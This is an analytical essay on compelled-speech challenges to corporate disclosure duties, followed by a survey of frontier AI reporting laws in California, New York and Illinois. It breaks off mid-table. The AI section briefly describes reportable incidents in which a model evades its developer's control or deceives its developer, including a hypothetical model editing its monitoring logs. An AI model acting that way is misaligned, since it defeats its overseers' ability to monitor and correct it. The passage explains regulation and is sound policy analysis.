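Businesses have argued that requiring calorie counts on menus, disposal labels on light bulbs and reports on drug prices violates their right to free speech. They seem not to have challenged accident plans or emissions forms on that ground. There are six plausible explanations, which can be tested against the lawsuits. A good explanation has to fit the duties companies accepted as well as the ones they fought. It doesn't have to predict who won, because companies sometimes sue over having to disclose a plain fact and lose.

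### Timing

Perhaps the older duties were rarely challenged because they began before advertising gained First Amendment protection in 1976. An employer that opened its first injury log in 1971 had little reason to think of it as speech, and by the time the law changed, keeping the log was routine.

This explanation fits the injury logs but not the other three duties. The FDA's rule on drug reactions dates from 1985, five years after *Central Hudson*. The Supreme Court decided *Pacific Gas and Electric* in February 1986, and Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory that October. By 1990, when Congress required accident plans, companies could cite *Riley* as well.

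Old duties can also be challenged in court. In 1975, Congress required large investment managers to report their holdings. Full Value Advisors, a hedge fund, crossed the $100 million reporting threshold in 2006 and then challenged the requirement as compelled speech. In *Corner Post* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the six-year limit for suing over a federal regulation starts only when the regulation injures the plaintiff, so a new company can challenge a rule adopted before the company existed.

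Companies may have become more willing to use rights they already had. *Corporate Speech and the First Amendment* (2015), by the Harvard law professor John Coates, analyzed appeals court and Supreme Court decisions and found that businesses and trade groups had come to benefit from nearly half of First Amendment challenges. Amanda Shanor's *The New Lochner* (2016) describes a business-led movement to use the First Amendment against regulation. The title refers to *Lochner v. New York* (1905), in which the Supreme Court struck down a limit on bakers' working hours. Shanor worries that a free speech right against regulation has no obvious limit, because nearly everything people do involves communication.

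This history helps explain why suits have become more common, but not why companies challenged these particular duties. The drug makers behind the 2019 suit against Oregon were filing reaction reports with the FDA throughout, and they could have challenged that duty too.

### Plain facts

The older duties mostly require counts and calculations, which leave companies little to dispute. But they also require some judgment. A drug company decides whether a reaction was medically important, a factory may use engineering judgment to estimate a leak, and a chemical plant chooses its own alternative accident scenario. Companies could have challenged these requirements but apparently didn't.

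Companies have also challenged rules that require them to disclose plain facts. A 1998 Vermont law required labels to tell buyers that certain products, including fluorescent bulbs, contained mercury and did not belong in the ordinary trash. Bulb manufacturers sued, although they did not claim on appeal that the label was inaccurate. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, ruled for Vermont at this stage of the case in *National Electrical Manufacturers Association v. William H. Sorrell* (Walker, 2001). Chief Judge Walker reasoned that accurate commercial disclosures help people discover the truth and carry "little risk" of forcing anyone to adopt the state's opinions. Vermont therefore needed only a rational connection between the label and its goal of reducing mercury pollution.

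In 2009 the same court upheld New York City's calorie-posting requirement as a "simple factual disclosure" in *New York State Restaurant Association v. New York City Board of Health*. The restaurants objected that the city was making them present calories as the most important nutritional fact about a meal, but they did not dispute the numbers.

Limiting a reporting duty to facts helps the government win lawsuits more reliably than it prevents them. Factual content better predicts which duties will be challenged when one law requires both facts and something more contentious. Manufacturers made a free speech claim against having to describe products as "not found to be" conflict free, but not against the duty to trace their minerals and publish the results. PhRMA sought judgment on First Amendment grounds against Oregon's demand for the reasons behind a price increase, but not against its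 demand for the list price. These comparisons are unusually informative because the plaintiff, law and date are the same within each one.

### The regulator as the only reader

A company may be willing to tell an inspector things it would hate to tell the public. Full Value Advisors, for example, planned to buy large stakes in companies and push for changes in how they were run. It feared that their share prices would rise if other investors learned what it was buying. The fund could ask the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to keep its holdings secret, but it first had to give the agency enough information to judge the request.

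In *Full Value Advisors, LLC v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2011), Judge Brown of the D.C. Circuit rejected the fund's objection to reporting its holdings to the SEC. She reasoned that the SEC was the fund's "only audience" and compared the filing to a tax return. She asked only whether the requirement was a rational way to decide which information deserved protection. She did not decide whether the SEC could publish the holdings, because it might still have agreed to keep them secret. The U.S. Supreme Court refused to hear the case in a one-line order (*Full Value Advisors, LLC v. Securities & Exchange Commission*, 2011), which doesn't mean that the justices agreed with Brown.

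The trade associations that sued OSHA also distinguished filing from publication. They challenged the plan to publish injury data but not the logs. Yet the EPA has published the Toxics Release Inventory since 1989 without a known free speech suit, and in *NetChoice v. Bonta*, technology companies fought an assessment that only state officials would read. Companies do care who reads a report, but that can't fully explain why they rarely challenged the older duties.

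The U.S. Supreme Court's *Americans for Prosperity Found. v. Bonta* (2021), a case about California charities' donor lists, showed that confidentiality doesn't remove every constitutional problem. The opinion describes why donors were afraid. A contractor at one charity's headquarters had posted that he could easily slit the chief executive's throat. The donor forms were supposed to be confidential, but nearly 2,000 had ended up on the attorney general's public website. The trial judge also credited testimony from state officials that they rarely used the forms to audit or investigate charities.

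The justices struck down California's donor-disclosure requirement 6–3, according to SCOTUSblog's *Divided court invalidates California donor-disclosure rules* (2021). The majority did not agree on a test for other disclosure laws. ABA Journal's *Donor disclosure requirement violates First Amendment rights of association, SCOTUS rules* explains that Chief Justice Roberts and two others would have applied exacting scrutiny to every First Amendment challenge to compelled disclosure. That test requires a law to be narrowly tailored to an important interest. Justice Thomas preferred strict scrutiny, and Justices Alito and Gorsuch declined to choose one standard for all such cases. If a later majority adopted Roberts's position and read it broadly, exacting scrutiny could apply to a requirement to disclose an accident plan.

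On April 29, 2026, the Supreme Court decided another case about a government demand for confidential information, *First Choice Women's Resource Centers v. Davenport*. New Jersey's attorney general had subpoenaed a group of pregnancy centers that oppose abortion. According to the Iowa Legislative Services Agency's *United States Supreme Court Decision* (2026), he wanted the names, phone numbers, addresses and workplaces of nearly all its donors. The justices held unanimously that First Choice could challenge the subpoena in federal court before any court had enforced it. They did not decide whether the subpoena was constitutional.

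The attorney general had offered to keep the names confidential, but the justices held that this did not cure the injury, because donors might stay away to keep the government from learning who they were. McDonnell (2026), in *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport*, reports that Justice Gorsuch asked whether Alabama could have justified its demand for the NAACP's membership list in the 1950s by promising to keep the list to itself. McDonnell is a lawyer at Americans United for Life, which filed a brief supporting First Choice.

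In both cases, the demand harmed a group by frightening away its supporters. People who fear exposure may stop giving, which leaves the group less money to spend on speech. The Congressional Research Service notes that freedom of association includes, to some extent, a right to associate anonymously.

Hazard reports are easier to defend because a list of chlorine tanks doesn't reveal anyone's political views, and the drug reaction and injury data that companies submit leave out patients' and workers' names. But under any demanding test, an agency would have to show that it uses the reports. That would be hard for a regulator that had approved an oil spill plan listing walruses in the Gulf of Mexico, where none live.

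### Reports that serve other rules

Judges may also treat a report as part of regulating a dangerous activity. The FDA can use drug reaction reports to change a label or withdraw a drug. OSHA can use injury logs to choose which workplaces to inspect. Chemical plants must file plans and take steps to prevent accidents. Brown used similar reasoning when she compared the hedge fund's filing with other disclosures the government needs for its "essential operations".

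Most of the laws that companies fought lacked this link to conduct. Oregon's reporting law does not cap drug prices, New York City does not limit the calories in a hamburger, and the conflict minerals law does not stop a company from buying tin from a militia. In each case, the government relied mainly on readers to react to the disclosure, so a company that wanted to avoid the law's effects had to challenge the disclosure requirement. A chemical company would gain much less by defeating the requirement for an accident plan, because it would still have to follow the accident prevention rules.

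The Toxics Release Inventory is an exception, because it relies on publicity as much as Oregon's law does. Vermont's mercury labels are the opposite exception. Manufacturers sued over them even though the labels supported a state ban on putting labeled products in landfill trash.

The activity must also be something other than speech. California's assessments of risks to children were tied to conduct, since companies had to plan how to reduce the risks they reported. That didn't protect the assessments from challenge, because some of those plans would have meant removing content.

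### Licenses and goodwill

Companies may also avoid challenging these duties because they depend on their regulators, as drug makers depend on the FDA. A drug maker that sued over the duty to report drug reactions would also have to explain to the public why it wanted the right not to report deaths.

But other regulated companies have challenged their regulators in court. Pacific Gas and Electric challenged the commission that set its rates, and restaurants sued the city agency that inspected them. Cigarette companies challenged warnings that Congress had imposed in the same law that put them under FDA regulation. The Sixth Circuit upheld the warnings in *Discount Tobacco City & Lottery v. USA* (2012), with one judge dissenting in part, but the companies won their challenge to a separate rule limiting their advertisements to black and white text.

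Companies can reduce the risk of retaliation by suing through trade associations. Manufacturers, restaurants, drug makers and technology companies have all done this, so no single member had to lead the challenge. This protection isn't complete, since the Oklahoma judge dismissed the OSHA suit partly because the associations had not identified an affected member.

The explanation that companies avoid suing regulators whose goodwill they need remains most plausible for drug companies. PhRMA's suits were against Vermont and Oregon, not the FDA, which approves its members' drugs. The tobacco industry had less goodwill to lose. The explanation is less plausible for a furniture factory that reports to the Toxics Release Inventory, because the factory may need an air permit but doesn't need the EPA to approve each new product.

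### Other legal arguments

Companies that disliked a reporting duty had other objections available, and some of them were stronger than a free speech claim.

In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), salt producers challenged the Federal Trade Commission's demand for reports on how they were complying with an order to stop fixing prices. They argued that the commission lacked the power to demand the reports and that the demand was an unreasonable search. The Supreme Court rejected both arguments, holding that an agency may demand information if it has the authority to ask, the demand is not too vague, and the information is reasonably relevant. Justice Jackson added that corporations "can claim no equality with individuals" in their right to privacy. Employers did somewhat better in the later warrant cases over injury logs, but they still had to keep the logs.

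The Supreme Court held in 1906 that corporations have no privilege against self-incrimination. Even individuals must sometimes report their own accidents. In *California v. Byers* (1971), a driver challenged a law requiring anyone in an accident that damaged property to stop and leave a name and address. He lost 5–4. Four of the five justices in the majority reasoned that the law applied to all drivers and was meant mainly to settle damage claims, not to help prosecutors. A factory manager who objected to reporting a leak would have received much the same answer.

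Trade secret claims were more useful because they can protect one sensitive item without a judge having to strike down the whole law. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the manufacturer objected to a law that let the EPA disclose health and safety data about its pesticides. Monsanto made a constitutional claim that the government was taking its property, and the Supreme Court agreed that this could be true of some data submitted under an earlier promise of confidentiality. Walker cited the decision in the Vermont case to show where a company with a legitimate secret could find protection.

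Exxon defeated OSHA's rule on mental illness by arguing that the agency lacked the statutory authority to issue it. Judges generally prefer to decide a case on statutory grounds if they can avoid a constitutional question.

Still, a lawyer can make several arguments in one lawsuit. The associations that sued OSHA made seven claims, and PhRMA made four against Oregon. Full Value Advisors argued that the SEC was taking its property as well as compelling its speech. Adding a speech claim takes little extra work, so the availability of other arguments is probably a better explanation for why judges seldom reached the speech question than for why companies seldom raised it.

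### Long acceptance as an argument

At the end of his opinion, Walker listed other disclosure laws that a victory for the bulb manufacturers might endanger, including the Toxics Release Inventory, reports of water pollution, notices of workplace hazards, tobacco warnings and nutrition labels. He wrote that subjecting these "long-established programs" to searching review would be "neither wise nor constitutionally required".

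This is one of the clearest statements by a federal appeals court about an older hazard report, but it has little binding force because nobody had challenged the inventory in that case. Walker also noted that his decision covered only factual disclosures, and that requiring businesses to express opinions would probably raise different issues. He also listed Proposition 65 among the accepted laws, but the Ninth Circuit later blocked some of its cancer warnings. A law's place on the list therefore does not protect every statement officials might require under it.

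In the conflict minerals case, the D.C. Circuit was openly impatient with the argument that a duty is valid because it has long been accepted. *Nat'l Ass'n of Mfrs v. SEC* (2015), a law blog's summary of the decision, reports that the court quoted Charles Dickens's remark that "Whatever is is right" is an aphorism as final as it is lazy. That criticism is fair when the absence of lawsuits is treated as proof, but long compliance is still some evidence of how burdensome a duty is, because companies have had every chance to complain.

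### Scholars on the boundaries of free speech

Frederick Schauer offers a broader reason that lawyers may have overlooked the argument. In *The Boundaries of the First Amendment* (2004), he distinguishes whether the First Amendment covers an activity at all from whether it protects that activity. Businesses fix prices by talking to each other, for example, but courts don't normally ask whether a price-fixing agreement deserves protection as speech. Schauer argues that legal theory alone can't explain which fields are left outside the First Amendment's coverage, and that politics, culture and economics have a large influence.

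Schauer's account fits the early arguments over the Toxics Release Inventory well, since industry's long list of objections apparently did not include compelled speech. It also fits Brown's description of "oft unnoticed forms of disclosure." But it comes close to restating the puzzle, because it doesn't explain when lawyers will start to notice. The boundary of First Amendment coverage can also move. Securities regulation was one of Schauer's main examples of a field to which the First Amendment had not been applied, but in *What's "Controversial" About ESG?* (2023), Sean Griffith, a securities law professor, argues that the commercial speech rules apply there too.

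Post bases his distinction between public debate and commercial speech on democracy. Citizens will see their government as legitimate only if they can influence public opinion, so the government can't punish a television doctor for giving viewers misleading advice as part of public debate. Commercial speech matters because it gives people information they need to govern themselves, and a law that makes a factory report its emissions adds to that information.

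Post's account gives courts a good reason to uphold hazard reporting duties, but it doesn't predict lawsuits very well. Companies decide whether to sue based on how judges are likely to rule, and Post complained in 2015 that appeals courts were striking down more and more disclosure requirements.

Martin Redish, a law professor who has defended commercial speech since the 1970s, would give businesses much stronger protection. He objects that a consumer advocate who attacks a product has full First Amendment rights while the company defending it has weaker ones, which he regards as discrimination between two sides of a debate. One could extend his argument to hazard reports. Supporters of the 1990 Clean Air Act amendments used the inventory's figures to argue for stricter rules, so Congress had in effect made companies supply evidence to their political opponents.

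That objection is serious, but it applies more strongly to laws that restrict what a company may say. A factory in the inventory can still answer its critics, and has lost only the advantage it had when nobody else knew its emissions.

### Which explanations predict the lawsuits

The table applies the two most promising explanations, content and audience, to 14 duties. The third column shows whether the company had to take a position on something disputed, and the fourth shows whether it had to inform the public itself instead of leaving that to the government.

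| Duty | Adopted | Disputed position? | Company informs the public? | Challenged as compelled speech? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injury logs, as first required | 1971 | No | Only at the worksite | No known suit |
| Drug reaction reports | 1985 | Rarely | No | No known suit |
| Toxics Release Inventory | 1986 | No | No | No known suit |
| Chemical accident plans | 1990 | Rarely | No | No known suit |
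| Mercury labels | 1998 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Calorie counts | 2008 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Tracing conflict minerals | 2012 | No | Yes | No |
| "Not found to be" conflict free | 2012 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OSHA's plan to publish injury data | 2016 | No | No | Yes |
| Glyphosate warning | 2017 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reasons for drug price increases | 2018 | Arguably | No | Yes |
| Children's risk assessments | 2022 | Yes | No | Yes |
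| A company's own greenhouse gas emissions | 2023 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Climate risk reports | 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The rule that companies sue only over disputed positions correctly predicts 10 of the 14 rows, as does the rule that they sue only when they must inform the public themselves. The rule that they sue in either case predicts 12. It fails for the tracing reports, which companies had to post online but did not attack as speech, and for OSHA's plan. OSHA may have provoked a suit because it proposed to publish records that employers had long kept mostly private. Companies in the Toxics Release Inventory, by contrast, knew from the start that the public would see their figures.

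A simple cutoff date in the mid-1990s would do even better, with 13 correct, but that result is misleading, since most of the newer laws are in the table because someone sued over them. A fair test of timing would also include the many recent disclosure duties that nobody challenged. A cutoff date also can't explain why manufacturers challenged one part of the 2012 conflict minerals rule as compelled speech and did not challenge another.

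The content of the disclosures is probably the best single explanation, because it accounts for which parts of the conflict minerals and Oregon laws companies chose to attack, and it best explains who won. Audience comes second, supported mainly by the OSHA suit and the challenges to factual labels. The link to conduct comes third, because it explains why companies had more to gain from fighting laws that relied on publicity but does not hold for the inventory.

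Timing ranks fourth because it helps explain why the number of suits has grown but not what they target. The availability of other arguments ranks fifth because companies can and do combine them with speech claims. Dependence on regulators ranks last because, although it may well have kept some drug companies from going to court, a utility, restaurants and cigarette makers all went to court against agencies they had to deal with again.

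## What frontier AI developers must now report

The content and audience of a reporting duty best explain whether companies challenge it in court, and the new frontier AI laws vary in both. California requires developers to publish some documents and file others confidentially. Developers report both facts, such as a model's release date, and their own estimates of whether a model could help kill many people.

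Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. He had vetoed a stricter bill the year before. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 53 as the country's first frontier AI safety legislation. New York and Illinois followed with laws that copy most of California's definitions word for word. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says they use "the same core regulatory template" as SB 53.

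### Who must report, and on which dangers

SB 53 applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose AI model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Later training counts toward the total. For example, a model built with 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and improved with another 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> is a frontier model, because the total is 1.1 × 10<sup>26</sup>. The heaviest duties apply only to large frontier developers, whose revenue, combined with their affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

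Most of the required reports concern catastrophic risk. Under the statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), this is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its use of one, will materially contribute to a disaster of a certain size. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in property damage. It must also involve the model doing one of three things:

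- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or doing something else unsupervised that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evading the control of its developer or user

The definition excludes lawful activity by the federal government and dangerous information that anyone could find in much the same form from a source other than an AI model of this kind. A fall in share prices doesn't count as property damage.

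The definition sets numbers for the size of the disaster, but the statute doesn't specify how likely a disaster must be before the risk is "material". A developer that estimates a one in 10,000 chance of its model helping someone start an epidemic has to decide for itself whether that risk is material. The single-incident rule also leaves out harm that accumulates across separate incidents. If a model ran a thousand unrelated frauds that each cost $2 million, the victims would lose $2 billion, but no single fraud would come near the threshold.

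### The published framework

A large frontier developer must write a frontier AI framework, publish it on its website and comply with it. The framework sets out procedures for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, and the statute lists ten topics it must address. The most important are the thresholds the company uses to decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and the safeguards it applies as a result. Others include the use of outside evaluators, the protection of model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) from theft, and the risks of using a model inside the company.

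For each topic, the developer describes how it "approaches" the problem. SB 53 doesn't specify any thresholds, tests or safeguards. The legislature declared that the public needed "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", but the statute standardizes little beyond the list of topics that developers must cover.

Suppose two developers test nearly identical models by asking volunteers with no biology training to plan a laboratory procedure. Volunteers with ordinary internet access score 40 out of 100, and those who also use the model score 50, a gain of 25 percent. The first developer's framework sets the danger threshold at a 20 percent gain, and the second's sets it at 50 percent. The first developer must disclose that its model crossed the threshold and apply any extra safeguards its framework promises, while the second can announce that its model stayed below. Both have complied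 with the law, but a reader who compared only their conclusions would think the second model was safer.

The framework still has some force, because the state can fine a large developer for breaking its own rules. If a company promised to delay any model above its threshold, the state could fine it for releasing one anyway. The company could rewrite its framework, but it would have to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so outsiders could easily spot a weakened promise. This requirement also gives a cautious lawyer a reason to promise little from the start, and SB 53 has no minimum safety standard to prevent that.

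### The report at a model's release

Every frontier developer, large or not, must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. Most of the required items are routine, such as the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, any general restrictions on its use, and a way for people to contact the company.

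Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk from the model, the results of those assessments, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took to follow their frameworks. They can put all of this in the longer technical document, often called a system card or model card, that developers already tended to publish with a new model.

The company reports both facts that are unlikely to be disputed, such as whether a model supports Portuguese, and forecasts, such as whether it poses a catastrophic risk. Experts who look at the same test results could easily disagree about that risk. The developer chooses the tests, interprets the results and writes the summary, so the forecast that readers see depends on the company's judgment at each step.

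A separate provision bars a frontier developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. The ban isn't limited to required documents, so it seems to cover blog posts and interviews too. It doesn't apply to statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. An honest forecast that turns out to be wrong should therefore not violate the ban, but a forecast that the company's own tests contradicted probably would.

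### Filings that the public doesn't see

A company may use a powerful model internally for some time before releasing it, and a release report comes too late to reveal anything about that period. SB 53 therefore requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses.

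The word "any" could be a loophole, since a developer that made no assessment would have nothing to summarize. But a developer must follow its own framework, which has to describe how it assesses the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the developer's oversight. A developer that stopped assessing these risks would probably violate its framework.

All frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days of discovering them. The report gives the date, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident, and whether it involved internal use. Members of the public can report incidents too. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

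The statute recognizes four kinds of incident:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them without authorization, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer in order to undermine the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

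SB 53 requires developers to report only a few kinds of incident. If spies copied the weights of a leading model and nobody got hurt, the developer would not have to report the theft. A cyberattack that a model carried out without human supervision, costing businesses $200 million, would probably not be reportable either, because the damage is below the $1 billion threshold, unless the attack injured someone or the model deceived its developer in the process.

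Deception is the only category that doesn't require any harm, which makes it the most useful for early warning. It also depends most on the company's judgment. Suppose engineers discover that a model has been editing the logs they use to monitor it. If it did so during a test designed to provoke that behavior, they don't have to report it. If it did so during ordinary work, they must decide whether it was deception and whether it shows that a catastrophe has become materially more likely, so they have to make a prediction as well as record what happened.

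The incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general can send incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. From January 2027, the office must write a yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed, using only anonymized and combined information. Because so few companies train models of this size, the office may struggle to include specifics without revealing whose model was involved.

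| Duty under SB 53 | Filed or published | Past or future | Who sets the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Published | Mostly future | The developer, within ten listed topics |
| Basic facts at release | Published | Present | The statute |
| Risk assessments at release | Published as summaries | Future | The developer |
| Internal-use risk summaries | Filed in confidence | Future | The developer |
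| Critical safety incident reports | Filed in confidence | Mostly past | The statute, with some judgment by the developer |

### Redactions, whistleblowers and fines

A developer can redact parts of its published documents without prior permission where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without defeating the purpose of the redaction, and keep the full version for five years. Unlike the Toxics Release Inventory, SB 53 has no procedure for outsiders to challenge a claim of secrecy.

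The state will therefore rely heavily on employees to tell it what a company has left out. SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the attorney general or federal authorities about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the act. Large developers must also let these employees raise concerns anonymously inside the company and give them monthly updates on the investigation.

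Only the attorney general can sue for a civil penalty, which can reach $1 million per violation. Violations include failing to publish or file a required document, making a misleading statement, failing to report an incident and failing to follow the framework. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, the minimum for a large developer, $1 million is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. Penalties for several violations could add up, but a company that feared serious damage from an honest report might still find the fine cheaper.

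SB 53's penalty clause covers only large frontier developers. A smaller company that trained a frontier model would still have to publish the basic facts and report incidents, but the law sets no fine for failing to do so.

### What New York changed

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally tougher. It provided for yearly safety reviews and penalties of up to $10 million for a first offense and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version on December 19, 2025, after negotiating a rewrite with lawmakers, and signed the rewrite on March 27, 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The rewrite replaced the original text with one close to California's law. The rewritten law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

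The remaining differences mostly make New York stricter. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, instead of California's 15 days. The 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or when it learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. Once it has reason to believe this, it can't delay the deadline by continuing to investigate. California's law leaves more room for such delay because it refers only to "discovering" an incident.

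New York also requires frameworks to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each topic. Large developers can't develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement that covers matters such as ownership, offices and contacts. They must renew it every two years and share the cost of running the office within the Department of Financial Services that administers the act. Failing to file the statement, or filing a false one, can bring a penalty of $1,000 a day. For other violations by large developers, the maximum penalty is $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for later ones.

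The biggest difference may be that the New York office can adopt rules to implement the act, though this may go unnoticed in 2027. The office can also consider new reporting or publication requirements, including for information about what happened after an incident. California's Office of Emergency Services has no comparable power, and the state's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to some of the definitions. If any of the three states prescribes how developers must measure catastrophic risk without passing another law, it will most likely be New York.

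Two details of New York's act could matter in a dispute. The act states that it does not prevent a large developer from arguing that someone or something else caused the harm, which should make it a little easier to report an incident before anyone has settled who is to blame. SB 53 has no such clause. New York's confidentiality provision appears to contain a drafting error. It exempts internal-use assessments under section 1421 from public records requests, but the duty to file summaries of those assessments is in section 1422. The act elsewhere directs the office to accept the summaries confidentially and restrict access to them, so a court would probably protect them anyway.

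### Illinois adds an auditor

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on July 6, 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) identifies a yearly audit by an independent third party as the law's main addition. Large developers must file disclosure statements from January 2027, and the framework and audit requirements begin in January 2028.

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, neither the developer nor the auditor can have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make the auditor's fee depend on the audit's result. The auditor gets all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of documents the developer has published. The developer can impose security rules, such as making the auditor read documents on the premises without taking notes.

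The auditor then writes a report on whether the developer has substantially complied, where it deviated and why, and how well its internal controls work. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy on its website, and send the redacted copy to the state. This is the only requirement in the three laws that makes a developer publish another party's judgment of its conduct rather than its own description.

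This audit should catch a company that promises a test and never runs it, which is hard for an outsider to detect under California's law. But the audit measures compliance, so an auditor could correctly find that the two developers with different thresholds had both followed their frameworks. The auditor may recommend better procedures for complying, but the act doesn't require the auditor to assess whether a threshold of 50 percent was sensible.

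| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duty begins | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Deadline for most incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Incident reports go to | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
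| Independent audit | No | No | Yearly from 2028 |

### xAI's suit over training data

The first court test of an AI disclosure law involves California's AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI systems to post a high-level summary of their training data. Newsom signed it in September 2024, and it took effect on the same day as SB 53. It covers systems of any size that are available to the public in California. An illustrator who reads a summary might learn where a dataset came from and when the company collected it, but the law doesn't expressly require a searchable list of individual works (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*).

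xAI sued on December 29, 2025, three days before the law took effect. According to AI Law Wiki's *XAI v Bonta*, the company claimed that the law compelled speech, took its property without compensation and was unconstitutionally vague. It asked Judge Jesus Bernal, of the federal district court in Los Angeles, for a preliminary injunction, which would have blocked enforcement while the case continued. He refused on March 4, 2026.

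xAI wanted strict scrutiny. Bernal instead treated the summaries as commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*. Even so, the speech claim was where xAI came closest to winning. In a passage that The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, reprints, he wrote that xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of prevailing under *Central Hudson* but not a likelihood, which is what an injunction requires. He noted that consumers' curiosity is generally not enough to justify a disclosure law. But he thought further litigation might show that California had better reasons than "transparency for its own sake", and he didn't yet have enough information to decide.

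The trade secret claim failed because xAI had not identified its secrets specifically enough, though Bernal accepted that a dataset could in theory be a trade secret. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his complaint about the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals". To be more specific, xAI would have had to reveal more to the court about the secrets it wanted to protect.

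The judge held only that xAI had not met the demanding standard for emergency relief, and the company could still win with better evidence. Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* stresses that the judge did not find AB 2013 constitutional. This is more accurate than AI Law Wiki's description of the order as the first federal ruling to uphold a state AI transparency law.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, and argued in May that the decision was "flawed from top to bottom", as Moreno (2026) reported in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. California replied in July that the law serves an important interest in giving the public transparency, according to Weld (2026), in *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. That is a slightly risky way to put it, given Bernal's doubts about transparency as an end in itself.

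Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, which usually defends speakers against the government, also filed a brief. Its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues that disclosure laws can help people make informed decisions "as both consumers and citizens". The reference to consumers fits the commercial speech cases well, but the reference to citizens, which may be just as true, could help xAI, because the more a disclosure is meant to inform political debate, the less it looks like information for buyers.

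The judges heard the case on November 18, 2026, nine days after the Ninth Circuit's ruling on California's climate laws. *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026) reports that they appeared skeptical of xAI's position and cited the recent decisions on drug prices and climate disclosures. As of November 28, they had not published a decision. Questions at a hearing don't always predict the outcome, but both decisions favor California on factual disclosures, so the state seems more likely than not to win.

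Such a win would help defend the requirement to disclose basic facts in SB 53's release reports, which also describe a product that people can use. It would do much less for the risk assessments, which involve predicting possible disasters, because a summary of training data only describes what the company has already done.

### The federal government's opposition

Developers may not have to bring every legal challenge themselves. In December 2025 the White House issued an executive order that, according to IAPP, sought to limit the effect of state AI laws through Justice Department lawsuits and cuts in federal broadband funding. The order also directs federal officials to identify state laws that may make AI developers disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. This brings the compelled speech argument into federal policy, but judges still decide whether a particular law violates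 the First Amendment.

An executive order can't repeal a state law. The Justice Department would have to persuade a court that the law is unconstitutional or conflicts with federal law, or Congress would have to override it. SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law preempts it, but a president's preference for fewer state rules doesn't preempt it. The threat of losing broadband money doesn't seem to have stopped states from passing laws. Hochul signed the RAISE Act the same month, and Illinois passed the strictest of the three laws the following year.

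The states have also prepared for a federal reporting system. California can accept incident reports filed under a federal rule instead of its own if the federal rule is at least roughly as strict. New York would accept the same arrangement but wants copies of the reports. Illinois would count federal compliance as compliance with its whole act if the federal rule also requires independent audits.

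## How far the AI reports resemble the older ones

The table compares the four older duties with the four main reporting duties in California's SB 53.

| Duty | Fact or opinion | Past or forecast | Who sets the method | Filed or published | License or conduct rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical accident plan | Mostly facts and calculations | Both | The EPA for the worst case, the company for the alternative scenario | Filed, with limited public access | Accident prevention rules |
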